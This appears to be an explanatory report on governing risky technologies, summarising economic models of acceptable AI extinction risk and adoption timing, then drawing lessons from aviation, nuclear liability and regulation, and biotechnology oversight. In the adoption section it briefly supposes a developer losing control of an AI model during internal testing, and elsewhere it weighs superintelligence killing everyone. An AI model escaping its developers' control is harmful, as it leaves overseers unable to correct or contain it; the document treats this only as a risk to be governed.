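| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
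|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figures for infinite consumption look strangely low when γ is 2 or more. With γ = 2, Jones's assumptions give a year of typical American life today a score of 6 and a year with infinite consumption a 7. If living standards would otherwise never change, people should accept up to a 1 in 7 chance of death to move from 6 to 7. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain over their lives anyway, so the limit is 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

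Longer lives make so much difference because the model puts no such ceiling on the value of extra years. Someone who has every material comfort still gains from another century of life. In the surveys mentioned earlier, AI researchers' median estimate of the danger was 5% to 10%. With γ at 2 or 3, most of that range is too high to accept if AI only makes people richer, but all of it is acceptable if AI also doubles their lifespans.

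Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction then destroys more of what people value. If the death rate halves, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people also live longer. The 91% depends partly on assuming that births continue at the same rate, so the population grows faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

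Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would set the limits lower. He also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it, which Houlden (2024) adds in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing first is best in some cases.

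### Spreading a technology while learning about it

Even if a technology is worth having, society may want to adopt it slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but might prove dangerous. In the model, society learns about the danger over time and cannot fully reverse the damage in sectors that have already adopted the technology.

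A made-up example shows why waiting can help. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and society will know more in a year. Adopting it in translation now would bring $10 billion of extra benefits during that year, but cause $80 billion of irreversible damage if it is dangerous. In power grids, the extra benefits would be $20 billion and the damage $300 billion. The expected damage in translation is $8 billion, which is less than the benefits, so society should adopt the technology there now. In power grids it is $30 billion, which is more than the benefits, so society should wait. If a year passes without bad news and the chance of danger falls to 5%, the expected damage in power grids falls to $15 billion, and society should adopt the technology there too.

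For this reason, the best adoption path in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. In the example, suppose faster improvement doubles the damage the technology could do in translation once it has spread. The expected damage rises from $8 billion to $16 billion, while the benefit of adopting this year is still $10 billion, so translation should now wait as well.

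Companies adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. If they bear a quarter of it, they expect to gain $8 billion by adopting now in translation and $12.5 billion in power grids, so they adopt in both. A $13 billion tax on early adoption would stop them in power grids, but also in translation, where society wants them to go ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively favour combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular uses.

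The argument for gradual adoption is weaker if society learns about a danger only through widespread use, because slow adoption then delays the learning too. The argument also doesn't cover dangers that could arise before adoption. If a developer lost control of a model while testing it internally, restricting its use in power grids would come too late.

### The deaths that delay would cause

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

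Bostrom considers only people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately would increase their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

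These limits assume that the only alternative is never to build it. Society could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long society should wait, depending on the initial risk and how fast it falls.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months |
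| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause may be after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, so safety might improve quickly for a few months. In many of his scenarios, society should hurry to reach that point and then pause briefly. But the developer would have to hold back its most valuable product while rivals catch up, and the incentive to race may be strongest then.

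The results are sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the 97% limit falls to about 44%. The same discounting raises the best wait from 14 years to 76 when the starting risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year.

Bostrom's short waits also depend on simplifying 40 years of remaining life to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are fairly young, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies. With a constant death rate of 0.76%, the same calculation gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8.1 months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

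Bostrom leaves out future generations, which is the most important limitation. He says he is examining one of several considerations and that the best timing overall depends on the others too. Critics doubt that readers will keep this in mind. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, expected people to quote the calculation as support for going faster, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom is advocating "abhorrent".

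Bostrom's argument may also help explain why developers take risks. An older or sicker person has more to gain from an early launch than a young and healthy one, and an executive who hopes to live for centuries may accept a danger that would be indefensible if future generations counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. Such people could move too fast even if they feared disaster as much as anyone else.

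### When customers reward safety

Companies often take precautions that the law doesn't require, because customers avoid dangerous products. Commercial aviation is a common example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines competed hard for much of that time.

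A plane crash is immediate and public, and investigators can usually find the cause. Passengers can choose another airline. A crash may also frighten people away from flying altogether, so airlines have reason to care about their rivals' safety as well as their own.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety. It helps if the companies trust one another, if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if they all suffer when nobody is. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one. Askell and her colleagues think companies sometimes overestimate how much their interests conflict, so correcting that mistake could make cooperation easier without any change in the law.

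Aviation meets several of these conditions, but it is a poor example of a market working on its own, because regulators certify aircraft, license pilots and can ground a fleet. The safety record shows that competition and safety are compatible, but we can't tell from it how safe flying would be without those rules.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail even with them. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which was winning large orders. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed it.

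Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the planes only after the second crash.

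The MAX crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. At the $10 million per life that underlies Jones's figures, the deaths amount to about $3.5 billion. Boeing therefore had more than enough financial reason to prevent the crashes, and it was rich enough to pay for them. But airlines and passengers couldn't see the flaw in the software, and Boeing badly underestimated the danger. Customers also can't see rare, catastrophic faults in AI models. Two crashes exposed the MAX's flaw, and Boeing fixed it before the planes returned to service. An AI developer might not get the chance to fix its model if the first serious failure were the kind of disaster that Jones and Bostrom consider.

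## Did institutions learn to govern nuclear power?

In the 1950s, the United States faced a problem like that of Shavell's electricity company, which was too poor to pay for an accident at its own reactor. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than any other American industry could get, but a severe accident might cost much more. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, describes how the companies responded. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its Indian Point plant near New York City but wouldn't load the fuel until the insurance question was settled. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government helped.

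These companies were cautious about reactors, although judgment-proof companies, which couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, are expected to take too much risk. They had little to gain because nobody expected quick profits from reactors, and a lot to lose because an accident could have bankrupted a large, healthy business. Liability can deter a company that couldn't pay in full if the project is unattractive enough.

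Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. The government promised up to $500 million per accident on top of the $60 million from insurers, and nobody would owe anything beyond that. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily because he didn't want to give the industry a blank cheque.

It's hard to know whether private companies would have abandoned nuclear power without the Act. The best evidence is testimony from executives who stood to benefit from the Act. In 1956 Congress had come close to ordering the government to build six pilot plants itself, so if the utilities had refused to build reactors, the government might have built them instead.

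### Who pays after an accident?

In 1975, Congress began to shift the cost of accidents from taxpayers to the industry. It required the owner of every large reactor to contribute up to $5 million after an accident at anyone's reactor. When the 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, these commitments totalled $400 million. Together with $160 million of ordinary insurance, they reached the old liability limit of $560 million, so the government's share fell to zero (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). The limit has since grown with the industry's contributions. The table shows the current arrangement for a large reactor, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

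| Source of money | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|
| Insurance bought by the plant's operator | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 covered reactors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.75 billion |
| Congress | Whatever it decides |

The first three lines add up to about $16.3 billion. Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident might wait almost seven years for all the money. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict. Congress last extended the Act in 2024, by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

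The industry's $16.3 billion would cover some severe accidents but only a fraction of the damage from the worst. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024), which supports the Act, cites US estimates of $6 billion to $57 billion for the damage outside the plant from a severe accident. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. It involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for three would be $47.8 billion.

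### What is the limit worth to the industry?

A limit on liability is a subsidy even if no accident ever reaches it, because operators don't have to buy insurance for the damage above it. To value the subsidy, Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated what that missing insurance would cost. They had two pieces of information: the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of how likely a worst-case accident was. They then fitted a curve, the log-logistic distribution, which gives the probability that damage exceeds x as

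P(damage > x) = 1/(1 + (x/a)^b).

Here a sets the typical size of the damage and b determines how quickly larger accidents become rarer. The premiums provide evidence about small accidents and the worst-case estimate about huge ones, and the curve interpolates between them. The expected damage above the limit is the area under the curve beyond it. Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

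In 1998, the economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes pointed out that the calculation rested on a misreading of the terms of the insurance contracts behind the premiums. The premiums set the lower end of the curve, so the mistake affected the whole estimate, which they concluded was between four and ten times too high. That would reduce the $60 million to between $6 million and $15 million, and the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

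In the magazine Regulation (2002), Heyes called both the original estimate and his own corrected one unreliable at best, and said he didn't think his was closer to the truth. The method assumes that insurers know the real odds of a catastrophe when they set premiums, but they don't.

A made-up example shows how much the expected damage depends on the guess. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing more than $160 million in damage. If accidents ten times as large are a tenth as likely, the expected damage from accidents costing between $560 million and $100 billion is about $830,000 a year. If they are about a third as likely, it is $7.4 million a year. The first assumption implies a $100 billion accident once in 625,000 years of running a reactor, and the second implies one in 25,000 years. American reactors have accumulated only a few thousand years of operation, far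 too few to tell which assumption is right.

Whether the liability limit makes plants more dangerous is also disputed. A federal trial court found that it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court rejected this finding in 1978, in a case about two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas. Chief Justice Burger pointed to the strict licensing process and wrote that in an accident "the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest damages". The accident at Three Mile Island tested that claim less than a year later.

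### The agency with two jobs

Burger also argued that licensing would keep operators careful, but that depended on the agency issuing the licenses. For two decades that agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress had told it to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons.

These jobs conflicted almost at once. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was much less familiar than the usual water-cooled kind. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there wasn't enough information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend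 the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. In August it granted the permit by three to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor.

One of the commissioners who voted for the permit admitted that they would not ordinarily have issued it, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Walker and Wellock think AEC officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors, though they don't think the agency was indifferent to safety. Congress was pressing for speed, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called the "nuclear power race". The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in 1966 that did not harm the public.

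Congress responded to the permit quickly but only partially. Anderson attached reforms to the liability bill, which the AEC wanted too badly to oppose. The reforms made the experts' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. His staff also considered taking regulation away from the AEC, but advised against it because too few qualified people would want a purely regulatory job.

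By the late 1960s the AEC was losing the public's trust. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory it funded claimed that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the maximum radiation dose the AEC permitted. Most specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the danger, and most plants were already releasing less than 3% of what the rules allowed. In 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure people. The industry protested, and the critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits. An agency that people suspect of favouring the industry may adopt stricter rules than the evidence supports without regaining their trust.

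President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The change had support from critics who had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and also from President Nixon, who had asked for a new agency that could license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. Congress had studied the AEC's flaw in the first two or three years, but fixing it took 20 years and a coalition of people who wanted opposite things.

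Separating regulation from promotion helped, but the regulator was still subject to financial pressure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection by about six weeks. Its inspector general found that a desire to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision.

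### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

The same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did little harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo warning that it could happen again. The warning could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but the industry had no reliable way of passing on such information, and it never reached the operators there.

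Insurers opened an office nearby within days and paid the living expenses of families who left. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total for claims and legal costs at about $71 million. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, almost 14 times as much. Researchers detected no effects on anyone's health. Burger was right about this accident, because the owner lost far more than its neighbours. But the steel and concrete building around the reactor kept most of the radiation in. At Fukushima the losses outside the plant were enormous, and in an accident like that the limit on liability matters a great deal.

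The accident also showed that an owner might be unable to pay for its own cleanup. The NRC responded by requiring owners to insure against cleanup costs as well, now for at least $1.06 billion per site.

### Hostages of each other

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. They had learned that one company's carelessness could turn the public against all of them and bring stricter rules for everyone. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

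About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant for a couple of weeks. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and grades it. INPO also collects reports of minor mishaps and circulates the lessons, a service that Three Mile Island had lacked.

Three pressures make utilities take the grades seriously. Chief executives hear the results at an annual meeting with their peers, so a bad grade is embarrassing. The grades also affect what a utility pays for property insurance. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the utilities' insurance mutual requires its members to belong to INPO, so a company can't easily leave when it dislikes an inspection. Finally, the NRC backs INPO with its power to shut a plant down.

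INPO keeps its grades secret from the public. This may help, because staff have less reason to hide mistakes from inspectors who won't publish them, but it also means outsiders can't check whether INPO is doing its job. INPO uses publicity mainly as a threat. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, managers ignored INPO's warnings for years, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board and to the NRC, and Rees credits it with forcing out two of the company's top executives.

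The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. By the industry's count, the median plant had around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by about 2000. These are indirect measures of safety, since a plant can run smoothly while a hidden fault gets worse, as Davis-Besse did. But frequent automatic shutdowns strain equipment and give operators more chances to make mistakes.

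It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and many states began to let utilities keep more of the profit from a plant that ran well. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied plants that regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in electricity markets. She found that safety didn't get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners seeking profit have a reason to prevent the ordinary faults that stop it. Together, Rees's account and Hausman's results suggest that owners had strong incentives to prevent faults that interrupt production, and that INPO extended those incentives somewhat further.

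### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator had the same conflict of interest that the AEC once had. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its staff moved back and forth between the two.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for more study instead of building protection.

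Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said that both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all electricity at the site. The commission considered this regulatory capture, because the industry knew more than its overseers and used that advantage to delay or weaken rules that would have cost it money.

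Regulatory capture probably doesn't fully explain the Fukushima accident. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state owed the evacuees no damages, because the seawall it could have ordered would probably not have stopped a tsunami that large. Protecting the backup generators from flooding might have been more useful and cheaper. Still, a regulator that pushed its plants to match the best-protected one would have asked why Fukushima wasn't as well protected as Onagawa.

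Japan also offers a rough test of the argument against liability limits, because its operators are strictly liable for all damage, without limit. TEPCO couldn't pay, and the government had to rescue it so that it could compensate the victims. Unlimited legal liability had not made TEPCO build the defences, as Shavell's model predicts. Removing the American limit would probably do little for safety unless owners also had to prove that they could pay.

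Only in 2012, after its own disaster at Fukushima, did Japan's government create a new regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It had been public knowledge since the NRC opened 37 years earlier that promotion and regulation should be separate.

### The price of too much caution

Deaths from nuclear accidents need to be compared with deaths from other energy sources, because people who don't get electricity from reactors usually get it from something else. The website Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has killed about 0.03 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 2.8 for gas and 25 for coal, mostly through air pollution. The nuclear figure depends on how many cancers Chernobyl will eventually cause, which is disputed. But even 60,000 deaths, one of the higher estimates, would keep it below 1 death per terawatt-hour.

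A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year. That saves about 200 lives a year if it replaces coal, worth $2 billion at the $10 million per life used earlier, and about 22 lives if it replaces gas, worth $220 million. Modern coal plants with good filters kill fewer people than these averages suggest, so the coal figure may be too high for the United States. But $2 billion is many times Dubin and Rothwell's original estimate of the subsidy, which was probably too large.

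Heyes uses the theory of the second best in *Regulation* to explain that if coal plants don't pay for the harm they do, making nuclear plants pay for all of theirs could push people towards coal, the deadlier fuel. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because a government that wants to help nuclear power could give it money without weakening the incentive to prevent accidents. Charging coal plants for their pollution would be better still.

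Caution about nuclear power has done harm in Germany and Japan. Germany closed all its reactors between 2011 and 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures up to then were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from burning more coal. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths there to the stress and disruption of the disaster, many of them among elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes. United Nations scientists have found no illness among residents that they can attribute to the radiation. Some evacuation was sensible when nobody knew how bad the accident would become, but keeping people away for years needed a separate justification.

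It's less clear how much safety rules raised the cost of nuclear power. The AEC predicted in 1962 that reactors might provide half of America's electricity by 2000, but they provide about a fifth. Construction costs rose several times over for plants begun in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and many utilities cancelled their orders.

Regulation is an obvious possible cause of rising construction costs, since the rules changed while plants were half built and workers had to tear out finished parts. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that costs fell in South Korea, which built the same few designs repeatedly, and concluded that rising costs aren't inherent in the technology. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that these figures leave out interest during construction, which is a large expense when a project takes a decade.

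In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may explain part of this, because engineers and supervisors spend some of their time satisfying regulators, but the finding also points to badly managed projects. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and opened seven years late, even though the NRC had approved their design before full construction began.

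So the deaths per terawatt-hour are good evidence that the world has been too reluctant to use nuclear power instead of coal. They are weaker evidence that any particular safety rule was too strict, because some of those rules may be why the nuclear figure is so low.

### Faster licences

American politicians of both parties have concluded that the NRC became too cautious. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to change its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. He also told it to propose revised rules by February 2026 and finalize them by November. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, giving no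 public reason beyond a general claim of authority.

Some reviews have already become faster. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, and the commissioners approved construction in March 2026.

A deadline makes sense for a regulator that gets blamed for accidents and never for delay. But the reforms also revive the danger that people who want more reactors will overrule the regulator on safety, which the NRC's founders wanted to prevent. A commissioner who can lose his job for moving too slowly is in a position more like that of the AEC's commissioners in 1956. Nobody will know for years whether the faster reviews are missing anything, because most of the reactors haven't been built yet.

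Under the liability rules, the owner of a reactor that produces less than 100 megawatts doesn't contribute to the industry's pooled payments, and so wouldn't owe anything for an accident at someone else's plant. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors, a design that the NRC approved in May 2025. The plant would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay for further damage up to a limit of $560 million. That limit hasn't changed since 1957, when $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Less cover makes sense for a small reactor because it contains less radioactive material, but federal protection, which ended for large reactors in 1982, would return for a new generation of small ones.

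### What made learning possible

The institutions that govern nuclear power had time to adapt because the industry grew slowly. Walker and Wellock count only 14 American power reactors running or under construction in 1962, eight years after Congress let companies build them. Congress did not correct the AEC's conflict of interest until 1974, but the country could tolerate the delay because a weak regulator had few reactors to mishandle. The same delay would have been far more dangerous if the industry had grown tenfold every couple of years.

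The industry was also lucky that the accident it learned from, Three Mile Island, hurt almost nobody. The accident was frightening and expensive enough to change how utilities behaved, and they had time to apply the lesson before a worse one could happen in the United States.

INPO relied on conditions that are uncommon in other industries. Its members each ran a handful of large plants that could not be moved or hidden from inspectors. Most members were regional monopolies in 1979, so a utility in Ohio could tell one in Georgia how to avoid a mistake without losing customers. Regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety from customers. Companies that compete for the same buyers would find it harder to be this open with each other. This is a problem for Trout's proposal to copy the nuclear arrangements for AI.

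The pooled insurance also depends on being able to collect from reactor owners. The government knows who owns all 95 reactors, and the owners are unlikely to disappear in the years it would take them to pay. Such a pool would be much harder to build for a technology that thousands of people could use without a licence or copy onto a disk.

Other lessons don't depend on reactors being slow or large. An agency rewarded for any technology's growth will tend to underestimate its risks. Near misses are worth reporting in any industry where mistakes can be repeated.

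## Has the governance of biotechnology kept up?

Biotechnology's first safety rules covered its most worrying new technique and came within two years of biologists raising the alarm, whereas Congress took 20 years to split the Atomic Energy Commission and give nuclear power an independent regulator.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how little they knew about the risks, including whether an altered organism could threaten public health. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* calling for a voluntary pause in some experiments. The pause lasted until a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological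 sciences*). The participants, nearly all of them scientists, agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines.

A laboratory that ignored the pause could have made discoveries first, while its technicians and neighbours shared the risk. Scientists stopped partly out of conscience and partly because they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as Berg put it in a passage that *Trust in Science* quotes. By acting early, they kept control of the rules. *Pathogen Security* credits them with avoiding restrictive legislation, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, who came to regret supporting the pause, campaigned against any law.

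Some people objected at the time that the scientists were setting their own rules. At an NIH hearing in June 1976, the biologist Roy Curtiss said people might think researchers had a vested interest in the guidelines, and asked the NIH to consult more widely. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the NIH then published the guidelines much as the scientific experts had recommended. The NIH also funded the research it was overseeing, a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's.

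Other critics at the hearing complained that the guidelines wouldn't cover research without government sponsorship. Most companies followed them anyway, but no federal law required it. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that bound everyone, including companies. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of regulation around Boston, argues that local rules like this helped the biotechnology industry grow there by giving companies clear requirements to meet and an answer for worried neighbours. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies to the area in any case, so it's hard to say how much the rules contributed.

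Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence came in. The agency could do this without asking Congress, which is the kind of easy correction that Collingridge recommended. But because the technique was fairly safe, its record doesn't show whether voluntary rules would have contained something dangerous.

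### Making pathogens more dangerous

Late in 2011, news broke that two research groups, one Dutch and one American, had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research thought it would help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent, or that someone would misuse the results.

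A scientist who gets a striking result can expect a famous paper and another grant, while a pandemic from the research would hurt people everywhere. Journals could remove much of the reward by refusing to publish risky work. But *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals in which none reported ever rejecting a paper on security grounds.

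After several accidents at its own laboratories in the summer of 2014, the US government paused funding that October for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks of this work with the benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing projects case by case, though officials referred only a handful.

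A broader policy followed in 2024. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that earlier policies had lacked enforcement and that researchers had not acknowledged the potential for harm. The administration released the replacement almost 11 months late, on July 28, 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for any research the new policy might cover.

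The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of making a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if it could seriously harm society. The seven ways include helping the pathogen spread, resist treatment or infect new species. An independent panel must review projects that might come close to meeting this definition. Scientists have to declare in writing whether their work qualifies, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of those who say no. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

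Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on what the research could lead to. Scientists therefore can't avoid the policy by using an unlisted virus. But they may find it harder to tell whether a project is allowed, and the penalties give them reason to avoid useful work when they are unsure. Experts told Infection Control Today (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

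The new policy also has much the same gap as the 1976 guidelines. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report dangerous research even when that research is funded from other sources. Institutions that take no such money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would require legislation. Infection Control Today gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's starting date, but institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees, so it's too early to judge the results.

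### What is known about laboratory accidents

In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so they couldn't recover damages. Farquhar and his colleagues explain that governments paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

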